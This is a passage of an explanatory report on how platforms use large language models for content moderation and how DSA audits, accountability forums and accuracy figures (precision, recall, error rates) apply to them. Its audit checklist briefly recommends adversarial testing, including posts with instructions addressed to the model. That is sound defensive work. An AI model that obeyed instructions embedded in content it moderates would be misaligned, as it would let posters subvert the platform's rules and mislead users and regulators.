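# Auditing and Documentation Duties for Content Moderation by Large Language Models

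## How platforms use language models to moderate, and what accountability means here

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a service's own rules and deciding what to do about them. The definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which Wisniak (2025) reproduces in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, includes removal, demotion in the feed, loss of income from a post and suspension of an account.

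Platforms host users' posts and are responsible for moderating them. They have long used paid reviewers and classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort posts into categories. Some now also use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions. A platform can give such a model its rules and a post and get back a decision with an explanation. Often another company, the model supplier, trains and runs the model and can change or retire it. Duties to audit the system and keep records of it exist so that users whose posts are removed, and the regulators and courts that hear their complaints, can find out what the system did and whether its decision was correct.

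### One post through the system

Suppose a user complains about a stranger who shouted a slur at them on a train, and repeats the slur in the comment. The platform bans slurs but lets users quote them to condemn them. A small, fast classifier flags the comment, or another user reports it. A language model seldom makes this first check because running a large model over every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Platforms therefore tend to reserve large models for grey areas, such as sarcasm or complex harassment, which smaller models misread.

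The platform's software now assembles a prompt, the text sent to the model. The prompt contains the written policy on slurs, the comment, perhaps the post it replies to, and instructions on the form of the answer. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) illustrates two designs, a basic one with only the policy text and a fuller one that adds examples of permitted and forbidden posts.

The model returns a label, such as "hateful conduct" or "no violation", and may also return reasons. In the experiments in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the researchers first obtained the decision, then asked in a later turn of the same conversation for a two- or three-sentence explanation and word-for-word extracts from the policy. When a system works in this order, its explanation describes a decision that has already been made.

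The platform then applies thresholds, or numerical cut-offs, to the system's score. Suppose the system gives the comment a score of 0.88 for the label "hateful conduct", on a scale from 0 to 1 (the figures here are invented). The platform removes posts automatically above 0.95, sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a person and leaves the rest alone, so the comment goes to a reviewer. If the upper cut-off were 0.85, the platform would remove the comment before any person read it, even with the same policy, prompt and model. Platforms can also use model output to exempt posts from review. By early 2024, Wisniak notes, Meta said it was using language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rule.

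Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long threads for human reviewers and draft the explanation of the decision, so a model can shape what the reviewer sees. If the reviewer upholds the label, the platform acts on the comment and sends the user a notice, which the DSA calls a statement of reasons. The user can appeal, and the appeal may go to another person or back to a model.

The moderation system is the whole chain from written policy to human review, and a fault anywhere in it can change the outcome. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta did not specify which part of the system had failed.

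### From labelled examples to written instructions

An older classifier learns from labeled posts, not from the text of the policy. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators apply them by hand to thousands of posts, and engineers train the classifier on the resulting labels. The classifier then applies whatever pattern it has extracted from those labels, and Wisniak traces many inconsistencies to this extra layer between policy and decision. To change the rule, the platform has to collect new labels and train the classifier again. A platform that uses a language model edits the prompt instead, which OpenAI claims shortens the cycle of policy changes from months to hours.

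The same ease makes the rule less stable. Suppose someone changes the exception in the train example from "when the user condemns the slur" to "when the user clearly condemns the slur". The user told the story and left the condemnation to the reader, so the platform may now remove the comment. Decisions can also shift when nobody meant to change the rule. Language models are sensitive to a prompt's formatting and length and to where the relevant information appears in it, and according to *Case as Judge* (2026), even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on unchanged posts. An auditor who has read only the public policy therefore hasn't seen the rule in force, which includes the prompt and its layout.

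Using prompts also shifts responsibility within the company. *Policy-as-Prompt* describes how writing a policy and putting it into operation used to be separate jobs with limited collaboration, whereas prompts require policy staff and engineers to work together. An engineer who shortens a prompt to save computing costs may change the platform's speech policy without noticing.

*Case as Judge* proposes a partial return to examples, in which the platform keeps its deployed models fixed and changes policy by updating a store of labelled precedents. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that moderation depends on context, time and intention, while a model reflects past language rather than the way a community speaks now. The objection is strongest for words whose meaning changed after the model was trained. A platform can partly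 address it by adding recent examples and the surrounding conversation to the prompt, but someone must first notice that the meaning has changed.

### Three ways to obtain a model

A platform can build its own language model, host an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or "weights") on machines it controls, or send each prompt to a supplier's interface. In April 2025, Wisniak found that moderation systems based on language models still came mainly from the companies that develop large models. Other companies typically took a third party's model and either wrote prompts for it or fine-tuned it (trained it further on their own examples).

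| Arrangement | What the platform can change | What another company can change |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own model | Policy, prompt, thresholds, routing, training and the date of every new version | Nothing in the model |
| Open-weight model that the platform hosts | Policy, prompt, thresholds and routing; it can fine-tune its copy and chooses when to replace it | The developer can publish a new version but cannot alter the platform's copy |
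| Model behind a supplier's interface | Policy, prompt, thresholds and routing; fine-tuning only where the supplier offers it | The supplier can change the weights, safety filters and serving software, and can retire the model |

Auditing a moderation system's past decisions depends largely on who can restore the version that made them. A platform that hosts its own model can store the weights and rerun an old case, while one that uses a supplier's model through an API can store its own prompts and thresholds but depends on the supplier for everything else. Some start-ups fine-tune a large developer's model for moderation and sell the result, so a platform may depend on two companies instead of one.

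### How far deployment has gone

Outsiders know little about who uses these systems. Wisniak found hardly any information in 2025, and the best-documented case since then is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published that December, Meta described a test in which language models beat its existing automation and human review at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. It planned to move to such models over the next few years and rely less on human review.

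On 19 March 2026, Meta publicly promised in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) to deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and to rely less on outside vendors. It said it would deploy each system only after it had consistently performed better than current methods. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models and named Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied human moderators. Those vendors' staff number in the thousands, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

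Meta published several results from early tests, without the sample sizes or methods that an outsider would need to check them:

- The systems found twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
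- The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, where earlier coverage was about 80 languages.

According to a companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company moves to "AI-first enforcement" only when a system's decisions have been better than those of the company's most experienced reviewers in all tests. People still make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. Users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta does not promise on either page that a person will decide that appeal.

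Three months later the Financial Times reported a faster pace than "the next few years" suggests. According to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests, and Meta planned to reach 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. These figures cover only work that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers, and the 90% target applies only to some content types, so they are narrower than Social Media Today's (2026) reading that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. In Meta's own tests, also described in the Financial Times report, its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Employees objected that the models still blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of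 their performance, which Meta disputes.

The report also says that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also describes the switch. According to Meta's March account, the public rules stayed the same. The moderation teams did not choose the date of the switch, and in that respect they were in much the same position as a supplier's customers. The models had learned from past decisions by human reviewers, so labelled examples continue to affect outcomes alongside the written policy.

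Official figures confirm that the use of language models in moderation is past the test stage. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits them with a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had announced in March that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence, so the way Meta measures prevalence may have changed in the same months as its enforcement.

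### Accountability: an actor and a forum

Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. Companies and governments use the first sense when they call themselves accountable, and the word then means little more than "well-behaved". In the second sense, accountability is an arrangement through which someone can call an actor to account. This is the sense that matters for audits and records. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

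Under Bovens's definition, publishing information does not by itself make a platform accountable, because no particular forum has to examine it. When Meta introduced its figures for precision, the share of its removals that were correct under its policy, it wrote that they "will hold us accountable for continued improvement". They can do that only if somebody can question Meta about them and Meta can face consequences for a bad answer. Bovens accepts informal consequences, such as bad publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes a failure, for example, usually leaves the sanction to others.

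In moderation, the platform is the actor that must explain its conduct, including why it chose a particular model, prompt and threshold. A model can generate an explanation for removing a comment, but it has no duty to answer to anyone and faces no consequences. Several companies may contribute to a single decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. How duties divide between them is a separate question.

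The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, creates several forums by law. It applies to online services offered to users in the EU, and its duties grow with the size of the service. Platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts, send those statements to a public database, let users complain, and publish regular reports on moderation. The heaviest duties fall on very large platforms, which the European Commission designates for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess their services' risks and pay for an independent audit every year. Facebook is one of them, and Meta publishes a separate DSA report on it (Meta, 2025). The Commission supervises the very large platforms and can fine them, while national authorities supervise most of the others.

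Outside dispute bodies and courts are forums in Bovens's sense, but a platform's own complaint system is not, because there the platform judges itself. The yearly auditor is also a forum. It can question and judge the platform but not punish it, though the Commission can act on the auditor's findings and impose consequences, much as a parliament acts on an ombudsman's report. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups can question a platform in public but often cannot demand an answer, and Bovens leaves open whether they are full forums.

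The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is a harder case. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, calling for independent oversight and for Meta to publish its test results. In October 2026 the Board opened a study with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which asks the public how to test and audit such systems. The study also draws on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so the Board can ask questions that outsiders cannot. But the study will end in guidance, which does not bind Meta. By Meta's own count, it has committed to implement, or to explore implementing, 80% of the 326 Board recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. If it ignores the rest, the consequence is mostly embarrassment,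 which is weak but still counts under the definition.

A court may need the grounds for removing one comment, while a regulator is more likely to ask how the system treats millions of them. Bovens calls these differing demands the problem of many eyes. All these forums ask afterwards, because accountability in his sense concerns past conduct. By the time the user from the train reaches a court, the platform may have rewritten the prompt and changed the threshold, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

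## What a moderation audit examines and against what standard

Platforms have long published moderation figures that outsiders could not check. Zornetta (2026) considers the yearly audit under Article 37 of the DSA one of the law's most significant answers to that problem. In an audit, someone other than a system's maker or operator examines it against a stated standard. Two audits of the same platform can therefore reach opposite results if the auditors examine different parts of it or apply different standards.

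### The model, the moderation system and the controls

An auditor of automated moderation can examine any of these:

- The model. The auditor runs posts with known labels through the language model and counts how often it returns the right one.
- The moderation system. The auditor takes a sample of decisions that the platform made about real posts and has other people judge them again. The result reflects the whole chain and not only the model.
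- The organisation's controls, meaning the procedures by which a platform notices and corrects faults. Examples are written approval for prompt changes and regular quality checks. The auditor reads the procedures and checks whether staff followed them.

Suppose a platform approves every prompt change in writing, rechecks 1,000 random decisions each month and reports the error rate to its management (the figures are invented). Staff follow every step, and the error rate stays at 4%, below the platform's own limit of 5%. However, the model misjudges 30% of posts in one regional dialect, where a common greeting resembles an insult. Only one decision in 200 concerns that dialect, so the monthly check includes about five of them and the overall rate hardly changes. An auditor who only checks whether staff followed the controls will miss this fault, though testing the model on a few hundred posts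 in the dialect would quickly reveal it.

A model may label a test set almost perfectly while the platform's software, to save computing costs, cuts the post that a comment replies to from the model's input. The system then removes comments that quote a slur in order to condemn it, and no test of the model alone would reveal why. If a company keeps no dated list of changes, nobody can establish whether a system that works well today worked equally well in March.

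### The yearly audit, step by step

The yearly audit covers a very large platform's duties under the DSA, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out its procedure.

The platform chooses the auditor and must first check that the firm is independent and competent. It should avoid firms that have sold it related services, such as developing its systems or moderating its content. Even a one-off test of its moderation system for internal purposes counts as a related service, so a firm with inside knowledge of the system may be unable to audit it. The platform and the auditor sign an agreement that lists the duties under audit and the procedure for requesting data, and the auditor attaches the agreement to the report.

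Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls for each duty, including present and past measurements and the benchmarks it uses to judge its compliance. It must also explain its algorithmic systems and how they interact. The auditor can then demand any data necessary for the audit, including personal data, use test environments, and question staff. This right extends to material that contractors hold, although getting it from a model supplier may be difficult.

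The auditor then estimates the audit risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. Under the European Commission's definitions, this risk has several sources. Inherent risk comes from the service and the duty, and is high where users write in slang that changes monthly. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss a misstatement, for instance because the same model makes the decisions and grades them. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it.

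The audit then needs criteria for judging whether the platform has met each duty, and a materiality threshold, which is the size of deviation that would affect the conclusion. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the accounting firm EY marked a duty as failed if a control had not worked properly for at least 95% of the year, or if EY found or projected an error of more than 5% against the audit criteria. It could also do so for other serious deviations. A control could thus be out of action for 18 days in a year and still meet the 95% requirement. A short fault, such as the bug that more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025, could fall below the threshold unless the auditor judged it serious for other reasons.

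To gather evidence, the auditor can combine several procedures, and the European Commission makes only some of them compulsory for every duty.

| Procedure | Example in moderation | When the auditor must use it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and tests of internal controls | Check whether staff approved each prompt change and whether the monthly quality check took place | For every duty |
| Substantive analysis, in which the auditor assesses information to infer whether the platform complied | Compare decision logs with the published number of removals | For every duty |
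| Tests of compliance, including tests of algorithms | Run posts through the system and compare the results with correct labels | Where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary |

If the auditor uses a sample, the platform may not interfere in its selection. The sample must represent the whole audit period and account for changes to the service and, where appropriate, particular groups such as minors and minorities. For example, if a platform replaced its language model in March, a sample taken only from May would miss the old model's decisions. The auditor must justify the sample size and sampling method in the report.

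The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor must document when a platform broke a duty for only part of the year. If the evidence does not allow a conclusion, the auditor must explain why. The platform responds with an implementation report explaining what it will do about the recommendations and why it rejects any of them.

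Each conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", a term from professional auditing for a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. Auditors in the first round worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Reasonable assurance applies to the finding that a platform met a duty, so an auditor can be reasonably sure that a platform sent users statements of reasons and still have no view on whether the removals were right.

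### Rules for testing algorithms and language models

An audit can cover a moderation system for two reasons. Some duties apply to the system directly, such as enforcing the platform's terms diligently and reporting the system's accuracy. The platform also uses the system as a control to meet other duties, such as limiting the spread of illegal content.

The European Commission mentions language models in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law. To assess whether a platform has dealt with the risks of "applications based on large-scale language models", the auditor should first examine the platform's controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. The Commission's examples of such applications are chat functions and recommender systems, which select what users see. It does not mention moderation there, but the list is open, and in another recital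 it tells auditors to adapt their methods to the technology, including "generative models or other classifiers". If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine methods, such as studying logs and running tests in a simulated environment. Starting with the controls has a drawback in a case like the dialect example, because well-kept controls would give the auditor little reason to test further.

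Under a further, more demanding recital, methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests", such as independently reproducing accuracy figures, running experiments in a test environment and adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make the system fail. But recitals guide the reading of a law and do not create duties by themselves. Under Article 10, which is binding, an auditor who has no reasonable doubts about compliance and sees no other need for tests can finish the audit without running the moderation system.

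Another part of Article 10 gives auditors a firmer basis for checking accuracy. When the DSA requires a platform to publish information, the auditor must assess whether that information is free from material error or omission. This includes indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, which very large platforms must break down by official EU language.

TikTok (2025), for example, reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. To reproduce the figure, an auditor would ask which decisions TikTok counts and how it defines a correct one. Recalculating the percentage from TikTok's own labels would only check the arithmetic, so the auditor would then draw a new random sample, have trained reviewers judge the posts without seeing TikTok's decisions, and compare the resulting accuracy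 rate with the reported one.

### The platform's own benchmarks

A weakness of the rules is that the platform can influence the criteria for its own audit. Under Article 10, the auditor defines the criteria "on the basis of" information from the platform, including the platform's own benchmarks. In EY's 2025 audit of Google's app store, published as Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025), Google's management accepted responsibility for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks". EY therefore audited Google against the company's own interpretation of the rules.

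There are practical reasons for this arrangement. The DSA uses open terms such as "timely" and "diligent", which someone has to turn into numbers before an auditor can measure compliance, and the platform knows which numbers its systems can produce. The auditors are accountants, not judges, and if each firm applied its own reading of the law, results would differ for reasons unrelated to the platforms. Publication also opens the benchmarks to criticism. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that Facebook counts a complaint as handled in time if it decides within 72 hours. It also reports that Facebook first acts against users who frequently post manifestly illegal content after seven violations in a year, when it blocks them for 24 hours. Holznagel finds that threshold surprisingly lenient, a criticism that was possible only because Facebook had to disclose the number.

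The objection is that an auditor may end up checking only whether a platform follows its own rules. Article 14(4) of the DSA obliges platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" with due regard to users' rights, including freedom of expression. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the accounting firm BDO's audit of the social network X for August 2024 to June 2025, defines the quoted phrase as "Performed in accordance with X's policies." Outsiders can at least criticise a 72-hour limit, and an auditor can time it. BDO's definition leaves nothing to measure, because no policy can be disproportionate if "proportionate" means "in line with the policy". If a platform banned every quotation of a slur, even by victims who report abuse, a model that removed all such posts would pass the audit.

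Holznagel argues that auditors may use platforms' benchmarks as metrics but not to decide what the law means, since Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA. The European Commission's delegated regulation does not fully support this reading. Under one of its recitals, an auditor who finds a platform compliant by the platform's own benchmarks but has remarks about them should give a "positive with comments" opinion. This suggests that auditors may criticise a benchmark but must still apply it. However, a delegated regulation cannot lower the requirements of the law it supplements, so Holznagel's reading is better where a benchmark plainly falls short of the DSA.

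Auditors can take a position of their own. When the consulting firm FTI audited X in the first round, it used readability tests to decide whether X's terms were written in clear language. In 2026 FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running and rejected the site's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

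Official guidance makes this easier. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and according to Scott and Jahangir, most companies now compare their procedures with them. KPMG staff expected this in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which describes the guidelines as a possible, non-binding "comply or explain" benchmark that auditors can challenge. Guidelines on the accuracy of automated moderation would give auditors a similar outside standard.

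### Results of two audit years

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits, published in late 2024 and late 2025. KPMG sells DSA audits and audited TikTok in the first round, so it is reviewing its own market. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Results improved for some duties close to moderation and worsened for others.

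| Duty | Negative conclusions, first round | Negative conclusions, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided (Article 16.5) | 15% | 43% |
| Process those reports properly (Article 16.6) | 36% | 14% |
| Send users a statement of reasons (Article 17.1) | 26% | 5% |
| Notify users of the decision on a complaint (Article 20.5) | 15% | 24% |
| Publish complete moderation reports (Article 15.1) | 31% | 22% |

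These figures are weak evidence that moderation itself improved. The overall shares exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, and the second round included four services that had not been audited before. Many of the negative findings concern lateness or missing information, which a platform can correct without reducing the number of posts it wrongly removes. No service in the second round received a negative conclusion on the duty to enforce rules diligently and proportionately, but for that duty auditors mostly relied on processes and controls they had already examined for other duties.

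Overall opinions are even less informative, because 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative one. Google objects to the rule behind this, arguing that it treats an isolated lapse in documentation like a systemic failure. EY found that Google's five services had met 331 of 352 audited duties, or 94%, yet each received a negative overall opinion. The rule does prevent a platform from offsetting a broken complaint system with a well-designed contact page, but a reader who wants to know about moderation has to read the conclusion on each duty.

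Some of those conclusions show odd priorities. YouTube received a negative conclusion on its hate speech commitments because it handled two notices from trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports take priority) later than its own benchmark allowed. But KPMG found "positive with comments" conclusions for platforms whose reports lacked accuracy and error rates for automated moderation. Auditors can easily prove that a platform handled a notice late, but few have an agreed standard for how accurate a system should be.

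### How auditors tested automated systems

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques that ISAE 3000 gives auditors: inspection of documents or settings, observation of a procedure, questions to staff, confirmation by outsiders, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out a procedure independently. Auditors developed these techniques for accounts and approval processes, which stay the same until somebody changes them, so a check on one day is some evidence about the next. That inference is less safe for a language model that a supplier can change.

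Solarova and colleagues studied the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They looked at duties on recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data, so their findings are not direct evidence about moderation. They found that auditors used inconsistent methods for identical duties and examined AI systems in little technical depth. They also cite an earlier study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be checking the system against a false description of how it works. Solarova and colleagues propose simulating users and recording how the algorithm responds. The equivalent in moderation is to submit test posts, preferably in a closed environment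 where no real user sees them.

Holznagel reached a similar view after reading most of the first-round reports. For one duty, EY reported inspecting "a submission" through Facebook's reporting tool and seeing a confirmation arrive. Holznagel would have expected auditors to send many reports and watch what happened. EY's report on YouTube also excluded assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. If auditors make the same exclusion for a moderation system built on a language model, the public learns nothing from the audit about the part that makes most of the decisions.

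BDO's audit of X is an example of what an auditor may do instead of testing. Article 15(1) requires a public report on moderation, with a description of automated tools, their accuracy indicators and possible error rate, and any safeguards. BDO copied this text into its audit criteria and set no materiality threshold. In eleven steps, it asked X about the report, confirmed that the report was online, readable and published at least once a year, and reviewed its contents. BDO found that the report included the number of official orders and user notices, the notices that X had processed by automated means, the median handling times, the types of restriction, information on automated tools and staff training, and the number of complaints and reversed decisions.

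None of the eleven steps mentions accuracy indicators or error rates, although BDO had quoted that requirement in its criteria, and none describes comparing the published numbers with X's internal data. BDO's conclusion was "positive". Other auditors evidently made such comparisons, since KPMG reports that some found mismatches between platforms' source data and published reports.

BDO's work on Article 14(4) was even shorter. BDO asked X whether the company enforced its rules diligently and proportionately, read X's rules and terms of service, and concluded that X had complied. It described no sample of removed posts. BDO also reached a "positive" conclusion on X's duty to explain its moderation in clear terms, although it wrote in the accompanying sentence that X "partially complied". It recommended no improvement.

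### Investigations and a change of auditor

Many auditors gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating. According to Holznagel, EY did this for fourteen of Facebook's duties in the first round, including the duties to provide statements of reasons and a working complaint system. EY argued that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. Albert explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong, had recommended this approach for many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

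The delegated regulation allows an auditor to withhold a conclusion when the evidence does not support one. But the possibility that a regulator knows more does not reduce the evidence the auditor can collect, and EY itself said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Under Article 10, outside indications of a problem are grounds for reasonable doubt and therefore for more testing. Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as one such indication and finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip the duties concerned.

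An auditor can reach conclusions while the Commission is investigating the same subject, as FTI did in its first-round audit of X. FTI reached negative conclusions on two of the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Among other things, it found gaps in how X had assessed the effect of its content moderation on those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the risk that the Commission might decide differently, and then replaced FTI with BDO.

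BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation. For another fourteen, X had reported no relevant events during the period, so BDO examined only the design of X's processes. These included the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. An auditor might have tested whether it was plausible that a platform of that size had no such cases. The remaining 51 conclusions were positive or positive with comments. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the ten provisions on which it reached no conclusion, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

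Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and other EU audit regimes require rotation to protect independence. X's motives are unknown, but only two of the nineteen companies or services audited in both rounds changed auditors. Albert considers X's choice conspicuous because BDO could be expected to withhold the judgements that FTI had made. X's negative conclusions disappeared from one year to the next, although X had not adopted FTI's recommendations on those duties. A platform that selects and pays its auditor can always look for a less demanding one. The independence rules do not prevent this, because they mainly exclude conflicts of interest that exist before the appointment.

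### What an audit of a language-model moderation system should cover

The delegated regulation already permits most of the following work, and the published audits suggest why it needs spelling out. The auditor should:

1. State each duty, the auditor's own reading of it and the platform's benchmark, and explain whether the benchmark is strict enough to satisfy the law.
2. Trace the route of a post from the first flag to the appeal, including posts that software exempts from review, and note which company runs each part.
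3. Compare the public policy with the full prompt, including examples and formatting instructions.
4. List every change to the policy, prompt, model, thresholds and routing during the period, and sample decisions from before and after each major change.
5. Run the same labelled posts through the model alone and through the whole system, to find out where mistakes arise.
6. Have reviewers who cannot see the original outcome judge a random sample of removed posts and another of posts left up, and reproduce any accuracy figure that the platform has published.
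7. Take extra samples from smaller languages and groups, and test pairs of posts that differ only in the group they mention.
8. Try to defeat the system with misspelled slurs, coded expressions and posts that contain instructions addressed to the model.
9. Give human reviewers some cases in which the model's label is wrong, and count how many they correct.
10. Compare statements of reasons with the internal records of the same decisions, and follow a sample of complaints to their outcome.
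11. Alter a prompt or threshold in a test environment and see whether the platform's monitoring detects the fault.
12. Publish the sample sizes, margins of error and failure thresholds, and name every part of the system left untested, with the reason.

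## Error rates: what an accuracy figure does and does not show

A moderation system can make two kinds of mistake. It can remove a post that the policy permits (a false positive) or leave up a post that the policy forbids (a false negative). An accuracy figure counts both together. Because most posts on a large platform break no rule, the figure can be high even when the system misses most violations.

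### Four measures and one example

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 10,000 of them violate the platform's policy (the figures are invented). The system removes 8,000 posts, 7,800 of them correctly. It has therefore removed 200 permitted posts and left 2,200 violations up. The other 989,800 posts are permitted and stay up.

| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions | (7,800 + 989,800) ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.76% |
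| Precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | 7,800 ÷ 8,000 = 97.5% |
| Recall | Correct removals ÷ all violating posts | 7,800 ÷ 10,000 = 78% |
| False-positive rate | Wrong removals ÷ all permitted posts | 200 ÷ 990,000 = 0.02% |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures here. A system that removed nothing would be right about all 990,000 permitted posts and have an accuracy of 99%, less than one percentage point below the system in the example.

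The 200 wrong removals are 2.5% of all removals but only 0.02% of permitted posts, and a platform can truthfully publish either number. Meta published a similar pair for the third quarter of 2025. It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, but about one removal in ten was a mistake, since precision (the share of removals that were correct) was "more than 90%" on Facebook and "more than 87%" on Instagram. A user whose post was removed needs the error rate among removals. A small percentage of all content can also be a large number of posts. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

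A platform can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall. If the platform in the example removed only the 5,000 posts its system rated most likely to break the rules, and 4,950 of those removals were correct, precision would rise to 99% while recall fell to 49.5%. Suppliers therefore often quote the F1 score, which combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 86.7% in the original example. Huang notes in *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) that OpenAI's main evidence for GPT-4 as a moderator was a chart of F1 scores. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a platform may reasonably accept more wrong removals to stop death threats than to stop mild insults.

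An overall figure can also hide how the language model performs. Suppose a small classifier made 7,000 of the 8,000 removals, 70 of them wrongly, and a language model made the other 1,000, 130 of them wrongly. Overall precision is still 97.5%, but the language model's precision is 87%. This is a realistic risk because platforms tend to reserve large models for borderline cases.

### What platforms must publish

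The DSA does not specify which accuracy indicators platforms must publish for their automated tools under Article 15. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies accuracy, precision and recall in a common reporting template. Very large platforms had to use the template for the second half of 2025, and the first reports in the new format appeared in February 2026. A second round followed in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

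The template contains several requirements that could make the figures useful:

- Platforms must report separately on each type of moderation system, for example each classifier. A platform that followed this rule would give its language model a row of its own.
- They must describe how they calculated the figures, in at most 5,000 characters. Where possible, they should also describe how accuracy varies between groups.
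- In the required breakdown by language, a German video with English subtitles counts as German if it breaks the rules in its audio. If the violation is in the subtitles, it counts as English.
- They must state how much illegal or forbidden content users saw, for instance as a share of all views. Recall lacks this information, because it counts a missed post that nobody saw the same as one that a million people saw.

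But the template doesn't define the three measures, and its instruction to report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" is confused. A platform can calculate precision from removed content alone, but recall also depends on the violations that its system failed to remove. A platform that follows the wording literally will report some other measure as recall.

The duty also covers only automated tools. Platforms may report the accuracy of their human reviewers but do not have to, so the public often lacks the baseline needed to judge a claim that a language model makes fewer mistakes than people.

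### What the platforms reported

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first harmonised reports of eight large social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own overall values for the second half of 2025, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts in the set measured |
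|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
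| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The calculation works because accuracy, precision and recall, if they describe the same posts, fix the share of those posts that break the rules:

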